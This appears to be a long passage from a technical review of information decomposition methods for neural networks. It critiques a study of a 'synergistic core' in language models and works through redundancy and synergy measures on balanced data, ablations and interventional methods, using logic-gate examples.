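### Balanced and reweighted data

The most thorough fix that doesn't change the units is to use a factorial dataset, which contains every combination of the chosen features equally often. This corrects all three worked cases. The colour unit loses its redundancy, the cat unit loses its 0.252 bits, and the exclusive-or regains its full bit of synergy.

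Researchers can build such a dataset by drawing simple images, writing prompts systematically or pasting objects onto new backgrounds. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* uses a generative model to produce the rare combinations, such as landbirds on water and blond men. Each added binary feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features require 1,024. Features the researchers haven't thought of can remain correlated.

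Researchers can also select a balanced subset of an existing dataset, but the rarest combination limits its size. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) notes that this limit applies to subsets drawn without repeating examples, and that the method requires labels for the spurious feature. In a set of 1,000 coloured shapes with a match rate of 90%, only 50 are blue circles and 50 are red squares. A balanced subset therefore has 200 images, which makes the upward bias in estimated mutual information about five times as large.

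Reweighting keeps all the images but counts the rare ones more heavily. Each combination gets a weight equal to the frequency it should have divided by the frequency it does have:

weight of a matching image = 0.25/0.45 = 0.56

weight of a non-matching image = 0.25/0.05 = 5

The weighted frequencies match those of a factorial dataset, so the colour unit again has no information about the output. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 360 images. That is better than 200, but the estimates depend heavily on the 100 images with large weights.

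Reweighting the dataset can't add a combination of inputs that never occurs in it. For example, it can't supply missing photos with neither a dog nor a cat, or reveal the synergy of an exclusive-or whose inputs always agree.

A balanced dataset also changes the population that the result describes. If colours do match shapes wherever people use the network, someone who sees only the colour unit can predict the output 90% of the time. The 0.531 bits are then the right answer for prediction, while the factorial dataset is better for finding which features the output depends on.

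### Shuffling within classes

Another option is to shuffle the recorded values of A among examples with the same output. This preserves how A and B each relate to the output, but removes any further relationship between A and B.

Redundancy and unique information stay the same under I_min, MMI and Bertschinger's measure, because they depend only on those two relationships. Shuffling doesn't change the colour unit's 0.531 bits, because the colour still matches the output 90% of the time.

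Under these measures, shuffling can change only the synergy. For an exclusive-or with independent inputs, it reduces the synergy from 1 bit to zero, even though that synergy came from a real mechanism. The two noisy copies from earlier had 0.211 bits of synergy about an output that neither affected. Shuffling would leave all of it, because their errors were already independent within each class.

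Shuffled recordings also pair activations with outputs in combinations the network might never produce. For exclusive-or, half of the shuffled examples have the wrong output.

### Repeating the analysis on shifted data

A researcher who can't build a balanced dataset can repeat the analysis on data with a different correlation and see which parts change. A large change indicates that the first result depended on the data. For example, the redundancy falls from 0.531 bits when the colour matches the shape on 90% of images to 0.189 bits when it matches on 75%, while the shape unit's mutual information with the output stays at 1 bit.

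A result that stays the same when the dataset changes is weaker evidence of what the output depends on. Suppose the network has a third unit, C, which also records the shape, while the output still reads only B. Recolouring the images at random removes A's information about the output but doesn't affect C. B and C match on every image, so they have 1 bit of redundancy about the output whenever circles and squares are equally common, and no choice of inputs can make one vary without the other. To find out that the output depends on B and not on C, a researcher has to change the units themselves and choose what values to give them.

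## What does the synergistic core reported in language models show?

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activity of several language models and found what they call a synergistic core in the middle layers, with mostly redundant layers on either side. They then ablated, disturbed and retrained the heads identified by the decomposition. The term "synergistic core" comes from neuroscience, where Luppi and colleagues had used the same kind of decomposition on the human brain and found synergy mainly in regions associated with complex cognition and redundancy mainly in sensory and motor regions.

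### Two sources and their joint future

Both studies use integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues developed for systems that change over time. The sources are the activity of two units at one moment, A and B, and the targets are the activity of the same two units one step later, A′ and B′. ΦID decomposes the mutual information between them, I(A,B;A′,B′).

At each of the two moments, the units can hold information redundantly, synergistically, only in A, or only in B. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts, each labeled by how the units hold the information before and after the step. For example, Un_A→Red is information that only A holds before the step and both units hold after it, as when B copies A. Many older measures are sums of these parts (*DIPHINE*, 2026). Transfer entropy from A to B is the sum of four: Un_A→Red, Un_A→Un_B, Syn→Red and Syn→Un_B.

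Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only two of the 16. Red→Red, or persistent redundancy, is information that both units hold at both moments. Syn→Syn, or persistent synergy, is information that requires both units at both moments. Under MMI, the first is the smallest of four mutual informations:

Red→Red = min{I(A;A′), I(A;B′), I(B;A′), I(B;B′)}

The other parts follow by subtraction. (The study's methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas, the second of whom co-authored the study, state that it used MMI.)

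Here are the results under MMI for four simple pairs of units, in bits:

| Pair of units | Total | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same bit and keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both take new random values, but A XOR B stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pick up one steady signal, with separate noise (Gaussian, all correlations 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

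The first two rows are what the names suggest. The third is not, because two units that have nothing to do with each other get the largest persistent synergy in the table. It comes from the way MMI treats a copy of two independent bits, which it counts as 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The four parts that start as synergy must therefore add up to 1 bit:

Syn→Red + Syn→Un_A + Syn→Un_B + Syn→Syn = 1

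A alone determines A′, and B alone determines B′, so A and B have no synergy about either future bit by itself:

Syn→Red + Syn→Un_A = 0

Syn→Red + Syn→Un_B = 0

MMI also assigns the two future bits 1 bit of redundancy about the present pair, although they have none about A or B alone. Syn→Red is therefore 1. Syn→Un_A and Syn→Un_B must then each be −1, which leaves 2 bits for Syn→Syn.

More generally, if two units are independent, their persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller of I(A;A′) and I(B;B′), and their persistent redundancy is zero. A pair can therefore score highly just because each unit's activity changes slowly. I_min has the same problem with copied bits. A measure that finds no redundancy in them, such as Bertschinger's, would put the persistent synergy at zero and count both bits as unique information that stays in the same unit.

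### From sixty prompts to a ranking

The analysis of each model went as follows:

1. Take sixty prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, part-of-speech tagging, numerical reasoning, common sense, abstract and creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding.
2. Have the model generate a response of 100 tokens to each prompt.
3. At every token, record the L2 norm of each attention head's output. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, use experts instead of heads.
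4. Compute persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of units, and average them over tokens and prompts.
5. Average each unit's values over all of its pairs.
6. Rank the units by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rank a model's heads from lowest to highest on synergy and on redundancy, then subtract each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank to get its synergy-redundancy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. The scores of all the heads always average zero, so every model has a most synergistic quarter, however little synergy it contains. To compare models, they also rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes small differences between layers look as large as big ones.

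The norm discards the direction of a head's output, so opposite outputs such as (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5. The study's formula also takes the norm before the layer's output weights transform the head's output, so a head with a large norm may still add little to the running total passed to later layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

The norm can also change for reasons unrelated to what a head is doing. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, and each token supplies a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The average of n such vectors has a norm of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.5 after four tokens and 0.1 after a hundred. The norms of any two such heads shrink together as the text grows, so token position alone creates redundancy between them.

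The target in this calculation is the two heads' own next norms, and neither the correct answer nor the generated text is used. Riedl and Rosas define emergent behaviour by synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They treat synergy like that measured here as a test of "emergence capacity", meaning whether a system could support some unspecified emergent variable.

### Synergy in the middle layers

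In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, average synergy-redundancy rank was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite had the same pattern across its experts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues connect this with other research suggesting that early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers do more abstract processing, and late layers convert the result back into tokens.

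They also treated the pairwise values as connection strengths in a network. The synergy network had higher global efficiency (shorter paths between heads), while the redundancy network had higher modularity (a clearer split into clusters). Luppi and colleagues had reported the same contrast in the brain.

The pattern across layers is the best-supported part of the study. It appears in four model families and with two kinds of unit, although no model was analysed with both. The closest thing to a replication is Zhang and colleagues' analysis of maths problems, which also found synergy concentrated away from the outer layers. But that analysis used the same norm, pairwise method and MMI measure, so it would also have any artefacts they produce. A limited search in October 2026 found no published critique of the original study.

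The pattern's meaning is less certain. Position, punctuation, topic and the residual stream that every head reads from can all act as common causes of the heads' norms. If early and late heads follow these shared signals more closely than middle heads do, they will have more redundancy, and the middle layers will rank as more synergistic by comparison.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) provides some independent evidence that middle heads have less in common. It scored the similarity of attention heads without information decomposition, and found that those in the middle layers were more distinctive than those in early or late ones. This doesn't necessarily confirm the synergistic core, because distinctive heads are also closer to the third row of the table above, where MMI gives persistent synergy for units that don't interact.

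Pairing each head's series of norms with another head's series from a different prompt could separate these explanations. This preserves how slowly each head's norms change but removes any interaction between the heads. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the ranking would not be evidence that their heads combine information. Matching the two series by token position would preserve the effect of position, while shifting one series in time would remove most of that effect. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparisons of this kind, made by shuffling blocks of a time series, but the synergistic-core study reports none.

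The parallel with the brain needs the same caution. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, a review of such measures in neuroscience, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the properties of a statistical model with those of the system it describes. If one method gives similar curves for brains and language models, the two may be organised alike, or the method may be responding to something simpler that both have, such as differences in how quickly activity changes.

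### What the training checkpoints rule out

The pattern could come from the architecture, since a middle layer has other layers on both sides whatever its weights are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The earliest copies had no peak in the middle layers. The peak emerged gradually during training and then stabilised.

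The architecture stayed the same, so it can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model. But heads also learn to respond to position, punctuation and topic during training, so redundancy from shared signals would develop over the same period. The result therefore fits both explanations of the core.

The text may have changed as well. An untrained language model generates near-random tokens, while a trained one generates coherent sentences. If each copy of Pythia-1B generated its own responses, as the study's general procedure describes, the copies differed in their data as well as their weights. Running every copy on the same fixed text would remove the difference in data.

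### Ablating the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off more and more units, starting with the highest synergy-redundancy rank, and compared the effect with switching them off in random order. They measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the intact model gives to token x, and q(x) is the probability after ablation. If the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits (with a base-2 logarithm). Both models process the text that the intact model generated, which prevents one early difference from leading to a completely different response.

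In all four models tested, including DeepSeek V2 Lite, ablation in order of synergy changed the predictions more than ablation in random order, which was repeated five times. A large change doesn't have to mean worse answers, since a model could word them differently, so a second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of heads by synergy-redundancy rank, the most redundant heads, or randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

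This result is a success for the ranking, because recordings from sixty mostly simple prompts predicted which heads would matter on much harder problems. The theory of synergy also predicts this result, since losing either of two units destroys any information that requires both.

But the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the redundant heads mostly in the outer ones, while the random heads came from anywhere. So the comparison is also between layers, as in the ablation by Zhang and colleagues. The methods section and appendix describe no control group matched by layer or output size. Size could matter because switching off a head with a large output removes more from the running total, whether or not the head is synergistic. The study also doesn't report scaling the noise to each head's weights, and the same noise disturbs small weights proportionally more than large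 ones.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of a stricter test. Huang chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal did the most damage on a simple copying task, then measured the damage on new examples. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats per head (1 nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets matched by layer did as much damage as the chosen five, so depth could not explain the effect.

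The same test would be harder for the synergistic core because the core is so large. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the top 25% is 256 heads, which could fill eight layers and leave no other heads there for comparison. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) had this problem with a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate control group could have the same number of heads in each layer.

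A simple way to control for depth would be to ablate the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer, then restore them and ablate the less synergistic half. Both groups would have the same number of heads at each depth. If ablating the first group still did more damage, depth could not explain the difference.

Even that result would be about the heads, not the synergy between them. A highly ranked head can matter for a reason unrelated to its rank, such as carrying the last number in a calculation. The study removed heads cumulatively and didn't compare removing each head in a pair alone with removing both, so it provides no direct evidence that the damage came from disrupting combinations of heads.

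It also did not establish that the core matters especially for difficult reasoning. Other researchers have found that they can remove middle layers with little loss in performance, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those tests used tasks that require little integration. Checking this would require disturbing the same heads on an easy benchmark and a hard one. Huang compared copying and arithmetic in this way. Disturbing the chosen heads did 0.139 nats more damage on copying than on arithmetic, but random sets of heads matched that difference often enough to leave the result inconclusive (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

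### Retraining half of the heads

In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tried to improve a model through its synergistic heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They did this with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own solutions and is rewarded for good ones. They ran each version five times.

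Under supervised training, accuracy on MATH did not differ significantly between the three groups of heads. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples.

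These numbers measure how consistent the gain was, not how many more problems the model solved. A g of 5.0 would be a gap of about 2.8 percentage points if accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and about 11 points if the standard deviation were 2 points. The estimates are also uncertain because each group had only five runs. For a g of 1.4, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The advantage over redundant heads is much more certain.

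For each reinforcement learning run, the researchers reported the best of several checkpoints, which they chose using the same benchmark they report. This favours whichever group's results fluctuate most. Reporting average accuracy at a checkpoint fixed in advance would avoid this.

As with ablation, choosing heads by synergy also means choosing them by layer. A random half of the heads contains about half of the synergistic ones, and the redundant half contains none, so training a random half should give a result between the other two whether the benefit comes from synergy or from the middle layers. Training the more synergistic half of the heads in each layer would help distinguish these explanations here too.

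Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose that the contrast between the two kinds of training arises because reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs the core, while supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere. But the two experiments also used different data (OpenMathInstruct-2 for supervised training and the MATH training set for reinforcement learning), and both used a single small model, so it is too early to attribute the contrast to the training method.

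### How far up the ladder of evidence?

Riedl and Rosas give the most developed case for the finding, which is one of their main examples of emergence. They sort the evidence for claims of emergence into five levels:

- detecting synergy
- localising it
- identifying its causal role
- controlling it
- predicting something new

They credit the study with evidence at the first four: detecting synergy through pairwise analysis, localising it to the middle layers, identifying its causal role through ablation and controlling it through reinforcement learning. They conclude that the core is "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration.

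The evidence for localisation is strong if localisation means identifying where the ranking is highest. The evidence that synergy is present at all is weaker, because the measure can give positive synergy values for independent units. In their own guidelines, Riedl and Rosas recommend checking a method on simple cases with known answers, including one that distinguishes MMI from Bertschinger's measure. They also recommend trying a second redundancy measure and a second timescale. The synergistic-core study reports results for one measure and a delay of one token.

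The experiments at the third and fourth levels changed heads ranked by synergy, and so also changed everything else that distinguishes those heads. The guidelines similarly distinguish observational from interventional synergy and state that a decomposition of correlations alone doesn't justify a causal reading. They recommend ablation, which can show that a group of heads matters, but showing that synergy is the reason also requires controls that match the heads in other respects.

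Riedl and Rosas offer several conjectures for the fifth level. One concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. They predict that redundancy will dominate during memorisation and synergy during the jump in test accuracy. A gradual change that follows training accuracy would count against this prediction. They also conjecture that models trained to reason in writing should have less synergy at each step than ordinary models, because they can work through a problem over many tokens instead of combining everything at once. Equal or greater synergy in these models would refute the conjecture.

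## How can the decomposition be computed from interventions?

A researcher who sets the values of the sources directly can test combinations that are missing from the dataset. Three methods build a decomposition from such interventions: partial effective information decomposition, Jansma's decomposition of causal effects, and Stochastic Hi-Fi. All three can distinguish a unit that affects the output from one that only responds to the same input. But they define redundancy and synergy differently, and each gives a different result for an AND gate.

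### Setting the sources independently and uniformly

Yang and colleagues base partial effective information decomposition on effective information, a quantity from Giulio Tononi's research on consciousness. The researcher sets the sources independently of each other, gives every possible value the same probability, and measures how much information each source then has about the target. For a source A with M possible values:

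EI(A→Y) = (1/M) Σ p(y|do(a)) log₂ [p(y|do(a)) / p(y)]

The sum runs over all values of A and Y, and p(y) is the average of p(y|do(a)) over the M settings. This is the ordinary mutual information I(A;Y), calculated with the probabilities that the intervention produces. The parts are:

U_A = EI(A→Y)

U_B = EI(B→Y)

S = EI(A,B→Y) − EI(A→Y) − EI(B→Y)

Redundancy is always zero, because Yang and colleagues argue that independent sources can't have any.

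The method distinguishes the four networks from earlier, in which A and B copied the same input bit and the recordings always gave 1 bit of redundancy. If the output is A or B alone, that unit has 1 bit of unique information and the other has none. If the output bypasses both units, every part is zero. If it is A AND B, each unit has 0.311 bits of unique information and there are 0.189 bits of synergy. The method also finds the full bit of synergy in an exclusive-or whose inputs always match in the dataset.

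In the small network with two hidden neurons, the output is A + B, and the neurons are never active together. Setting each neuron independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability gives outputs of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the output's entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing one neuron's value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output. Each neuron therefore provides 0.5 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy, compared with 0.689 bits of synergy from the recordings under MMI. A quarter of the interventions produce an output of 2, which never occurs in the undisturbed network.

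For more than two sources, the researcher divides them into groups and subtracts each group's effective information from the total to get the synergy between groups. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the sources are three fair bits and the output is (X₁ AND X₂) XOR X₃. Together the bits provide 1 bit of information about the output. X₃ alone provides 0.189 bits and the others alone provide none, so the synergy among all three is 0.811 bits. If X₂ and X₃ form a group, the group provides 0.5 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy between X₁ and the group. The remaining 0.311 of the 0.811 bits are synergy between X₂ and X₃.

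Yang and colleagues prove that synergy always adds up in this way when a researcher divides a group further. Describing three sources then takes four numbers instead of the 18 parts of the full lattice. These numbers give less detail, because the 0.811 bits could include synergy between pairs as well as synergy that requires all three sources.

Continuous variables are harder, both because a uniform distribution needs an upper and a lower limit and because Yang and colleagues can't guarantee that the synergy will be non-negative. They tested a formula that shifts gradually from depending on one source to depending on the sine of the product of two sources. The estimated synergy rose from about zero as the formula depended more on the product.

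Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network they trained to forecast ozone 12 hours ahead at monitoring stations in Hangzhou. The sources were ozone and fine-particle readings that the network takes as input. Pairs of readings had some synergy, but the strongest effects between stations came from single readings. They stress that the results describe the trained network, and that the atmosphere may work differently. For example, emissions from traffic and industry affect both pollutants but were not among the inputs.

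### Can independent sources be redundant?

An AND gate with independent fair inputs has the same probabilities whether someone sets the inputs or only observes them, so the three equations again give S = 0.189 + R. Effective information decomposition takes R to be zero, so its synergy of 0.189 bits equals synergy minus redundancy under other measures. Under MMI, for instance, the difference is 0.500 − 0.311.

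Harder and colleagues would object that this ignores mechanistic redundancy. Setting the inputs independently removes only source redundancy, because the gate still computes its output the same way.

Yang and colleagues' proof that the redundancy must be zero relies mainly on the identity property and the target chain rule. For the compound target (A,B,Y), adding up the redundancy in two different orders gives:

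redundancy about (A,B) + redundancy about Y given (A,B) = redundancy about Y + redundancy about (A,B) given Y

If A and B are independent, the identity property makes the first term on the left zero. The second is also zero, because someone who already knows A and B can learn nothing more from them. The terms on the right must therefore add up to zero, so if redundancy can't be negative, the redundancy about Y is zero.

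However, the last term causes a problem. By the identity property, the redundancy about (A,B) given Y is the mutual information between A and B given Y. For an exclusive-or, this is 1 bit, because the output and one input determine the other input. The right side is then at least 1 bit, while the left side is 0. The AND gate leads to a similar contradiction, with 0.189 bits in place of 1.

The axioms therefore can't all hold, so a proof that starts from them doesn't establish that independent sources have no redundancy. This is another case of the conflict over the target chain rule that Liardi and colleagues describe. The identity property alone doesn't rule out such redundancy, since Bertschinger's measure satisfies it and still gives the AND gate nonzero redundancy.

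Researchers can still define redundancy as zero. For discrete sources, the synergy is then non-negative because it equals the mutual information between A and B given Y. But this definition limits what the method can measure. An OR gate gets exactly the same decomposition as an AND gate, with no redundancy, even though either input to the OR gate can keep the output at 1 if the other fails.

### The largest effect each source can have

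Jansma decomposes the size of an effect instead of an amount of information. His starting point is the maximal average causal effect (MACE), which is the largest change in the average output that a researcher can produce by switching a source from one value to another:

MACE(A) = max over a, a′ of {E[Y|do(A=a)] − E[Y|do(A=a′)]}

E[Y|do(A=a)] is the average output when the researcher sets A to a. The redundant part is the smaller of the two sources' effects, by analogy with MMI, and the rest follow by subtraction:

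R = min{MACE(A), MACE(B)}

U_A = MACE(A) − R

U_B = MACE(B) − R

S = MACE(A,B) − R − U_A − U_B

The parts have the same units as the output and are never negative. The method covers the full lattice for more than two sources, although Jansma considers about five sources the practical limit.

For an AND gate whose inputs are fair bits, switching A from 0 to 1 raises the average output from 0 to 0.5. Switching B has the same effect, and switching both raises the output from 0 to 1. The decomposition is then 0.5 redundant, 0.5 synergistic and 0 unique.

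These values depend on how often the other input is 1. If each input is 1 with probability p, the redundant part is p for an AND gate and 1 − p for an OR gate, and the rest is synergistic. An exclusive-or is purely synergistic at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is 0.8 redundant and 0.2 synergistic, because both inputs are usually 0 and switching either one to 1 usually turns the output on.

Redundancy in this sense means that either source can change the output, not that one source can replace the other. Take an OR gate whose inputs are each 1 90% of the time. Each input is a backup for the other, and switching one changes the average output by only 0.1, so the decomposition is 0.1 redundant and 0.9 synergistic. An AND gate with the same inputs is 0.9 redundant, even though it stops working if either input fails. Using redundancy to find backup units would therefore select the AND gate instead of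 the OR gate.

Taking the minimum also creates redundancy and synergy between sources whose effects add up. In one of Jansma's examples, a molecule forms from chemical X₁ at a rate of 10, from chemical X₂ at a rate of 1, and from the two together at a variable rate. If the last rate is zero, the chemicals don't interact, and doubling X₁ raises the amount of the molecule by 10/11 of its original level, doubling X₂ by 1/11, and doubling both by 11/11. The formulas nevertheless give 9/11 unique to X₁, 1/11 redundant and 1/11 synergistic. This artefact could be common in neural networks, because each neuron adds up its weighted inputs.

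### A test on words

Jansma also tested the method on a language model, a version of DistilBERT that scores how positive a piece of text is. He intervened by adding words to the end of a sentence such as "this movie is" and measured the effect as the change in the model's score. Since words can lower the score as well as raise it, he defined the redundant part as the strongest effect, with its sign, that both words can achieve.

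He chose three phrases to illustrate the three kinds of effect, and tried each with 25 opening sentences:

- "horribly bad" had a strong negative redundant part, since either word signals a bad review
- "not bad" had a strong positive synergistic part, along with a negative redundant part because the model treats "not" and "bad" as negative separately
- "really bad" had a strong negative part unique to "bad"

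Suppose that "horribly" and "bad" each lower the score by 4 points, and that "horribly bad" also lowers it by 4. The redundant part is then −4 and the synergistic part is 0. Now suppose that "not" lowers the score by 3, "bad" lowers it by 4, and "not bad" raises it by 1. The redundant part is −3, the part unique to "bad" is −1, and the synergistic part is 5. A simpler interaction score, the joint effect minus the two separate effects, would be positive for both phrases (4 and 8), although only "not" reverses the meaning of the other word.

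The results match how people understand the phrases, but three hand-picked examples illustrate the method more than they test it. Adding only "not" also leaves an unfinished sentence, which could affect the score for reasons other than the word's meaning. The sources were words in the input, so the results don't show which units inside the model combine them. Jansma suggests applying the decomposition to interventions on a language model's internal computation, but does not do so here.

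### Replacing features with background values

Stochastic Hi-Fi measures how much each feature improves a network's predictions. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* from a method that retrains the model on every subset of features. Retraining shows what another model could learn from those features. To find out what the existing model uses, they leave it unchanged and replace the missing features with values from a background distribution. A feature can be part of the input, such as an image patch, or a unit such as an attention head.

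A coalition, C, is a set of features that keep their actual values. The coalition loss is the network's average error when all the other features take background values:

L(C) = average over background values z of loss(f(x with the features outside C replaced by z), y)

Here f is the network, x is the input and y is the correct answer. The gain from adding feature i to a coalition is the resulting drop in loss:

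gain(i|C) = L(C) − L(C with i)

The parts of the decomposition are computed by comparing three gains from adding a feature: the smallest gain over all coalitions, the largest, and the standalone gain, which is measured when every other feature takes a background value.

U = smallest gain

R = standalone gain − smallest gain

S = largest gain − standalone gain

When certain other features are present, a drop in a feature's usefulness counts as redundancy and a rise counts as synergy. Redundancy, synergy and unique information add up to the feature's largest gain. Unique information can be negative, which means the feature makes predictions worse in at least one coalition.

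For pairs of features, Aghilar and colleagues calculate how much the presence of feature i changes the gain from feature j:

Δ(C) = gain(j|C with i) − gain(j|C)

The pair's synergy score is the largest positive value of Δ over all coalitions of the other features, and its redundancy score is the absolute value of the most negative Δ. Both scores can be positive for the same pair, because two features may complement each other alongside one coalition and duplicate each other alongside another.

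With only two features, each can join just two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing the other feature. Each feature therefore has two gains, one of which is its standalone gain, so at least one of R and S must be zero. For an AND gate with independent fair inputs, a uniform background and squared error as the loss, the average loss over the four inputs is 0.375 when both features take background values, 0.25 when one keeps its actual value, and 0 when both do. Each feature's gain is 0.125 alone and 0.25 with the other present, which gives 0.125 unique, 0.125 synergistic and no redundancy.

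This calculation averages the loss over inputs before finding the smallest and largest gains, as Aghilar and colleagues do in their study of attention heads. Averaging first hides the different result for the input where both bits are 0. For that input, either bit alone reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0, and adding the other doesn't reduce it further. Each bit therefore has 0.25 of redundancy and nothing else, in line with Harder and colleagues' account of mechanistic redundancy.

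Because the method uses the smallest and largest gains, a single unusual coalition can determine a feature's parts. When there are too many coalitions to check, sampling them can overestimate U but not underestimate it, since the sample may miss the coalition with the smallest gain. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Aghilar and colleagues prove a bound on this random error, but it requires many background draws. With ten features, losses between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.05 for every coalition, it takes about 2,100 draws for each of 1,024 coalitions, and the errors in R and S could still be as large as 0.2.

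The method was tested on a network trained on artificial data with eight features whose roles were known. Its estimates of unique information had a correlation of 0.98 with the true roles, and its estimates of pairwise synergy had a correlation of 0.91. The correlations for redundancy were much lower, at 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs. One possible reason is that the roles described the data, while the method measures how the trained network uses the data. For example, if two features duplicate each other in the data, the network may still rely on only one.

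### The exclusive-or of three bits

Aghilar and colleagues use a three-bit exclusive-or to argue that a single signed score for each pair of features can't distinguish unique information, redundancy and synergy. Researchers often interpret a positive interaction score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy.

Let the output be the exclusive-or of three independent fair bits, with a uniform background. If any bit takes a background value, the network's output is right half the time, so the squared error averages 1/2. The error falls to 0 only if all three bits keep their actual values. Adding a bit to a coalition reduces the error by 1/2 if the other two are already there, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each bit has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

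Aghilar and colleagues prove that two groups of common pair scores fail here. The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP scores are zero for every pair, because no two bits have any effect without the third. The Shapley interaction index averages over cases with and without the third bit, and gives 1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. A researcher relying on its sign would report redundancy for half the inputs, although the bits work together in the same way every time.

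The theorem applies to this example, but Aghilar and colleagues say it isn't a general impossibility result. A score for all three bits at once would also detect the interaction. Their own decomposition also has a limitation. It gives each bit 1/2 of synergy, even though the three together reduce the loss by only 1/2, so adding up the parts of different features counts the same improvement three times. In an ordinary decomposition, the parts add up to the total information.

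The paper also claims to prove that observational data can't separate synergy from redundancy without an intervention, but none of its four theorems shows this. Three concern the accuracy of the estimates. The remaining one, about exclusive-or, can't support the claim because its inputs are independent, so observation and intervention give the same losses. An ordinary decomposition of the recordings would also find only synergy in this case if the parts are non-negative.

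The four networks from earlier support the narrower claim that interventions can distinguish between networks with identical recordings. The networks that output A and A AND B gave the same recordings, but only the AND gate has synergy when a researcher sets the units independently.

### Different parts from the same probabilities

Here are the results for an AND gate with independent fair inputs:

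| Method | Redundancy | Unique to each input | Synergy | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI, from recordings | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | bits |
| Effective information | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 | bits |
| Jansma | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | change in output |
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | squared error |

The numbers in different units aren't directly comparable, but the methods also differ in which parts they find. Two find redundancy and no unique part, and the other two find the opposite. The inputs are independent in every row, so this difference comes from the definitions, not from a shared input or a biased dataset.

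Intervening determines which probabilities to use, but a researcher must still choose how to divide the information. They could apply MMI, Bertschinger's measure or shared exclusions to the results, and these measures would disagree just as they do for recordings. Jansma acknowledges that other definitions of redundancy would fit his framework and that critics consider MMI too simple.

### Which values should replace the originals?

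An intervention on some units leaves the rest of the network running on the dataset, so the data can still affect the result. Suppose a researcher sets unit A to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is A AND C, where C is a feature of the input. A's effective information is 0.758 bits if C is 1 on 90% of inputs, but 0.052 bits if C is 1 on 10% of them, even though the network computes its output in the same way in both cases.

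Stochastic Hi-Fi also depends on the inputs it starts from, even if the background stays the same. If the two input features of an AND gate match 90% of the time in the dataset, each feature's standalone gain rises from 0.125 to 0.225, while its gain with the other feature present stays at 0.25. Synergy therefore falls from 0.125 to 0.025, and it is zero if the features always match.

The choice of background also affects the result. Aghilar and colleagues compared a uniform background with one drawn from the data in three artificial tasks. Redundancy and synergy changed by about 0.1 on average, and by almost 0.2 in the task with eight features. The researchers therefore treat the background as part of the definition of what they measure and recommend reporting it.

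Jansma found a more extreme dependence in cellular automata. In rule 90, each cell's next state is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. The neighbours' causal power is entirely synergistic if the researcher assumes all states are equally likely, but entirely redundant if all the other cells are 0, because switching on either neighbour then switches on the cell. In rule 240, each cell copies one neighbour, so all the causal power is unique to that neighbour, whatever the states of the other cells.

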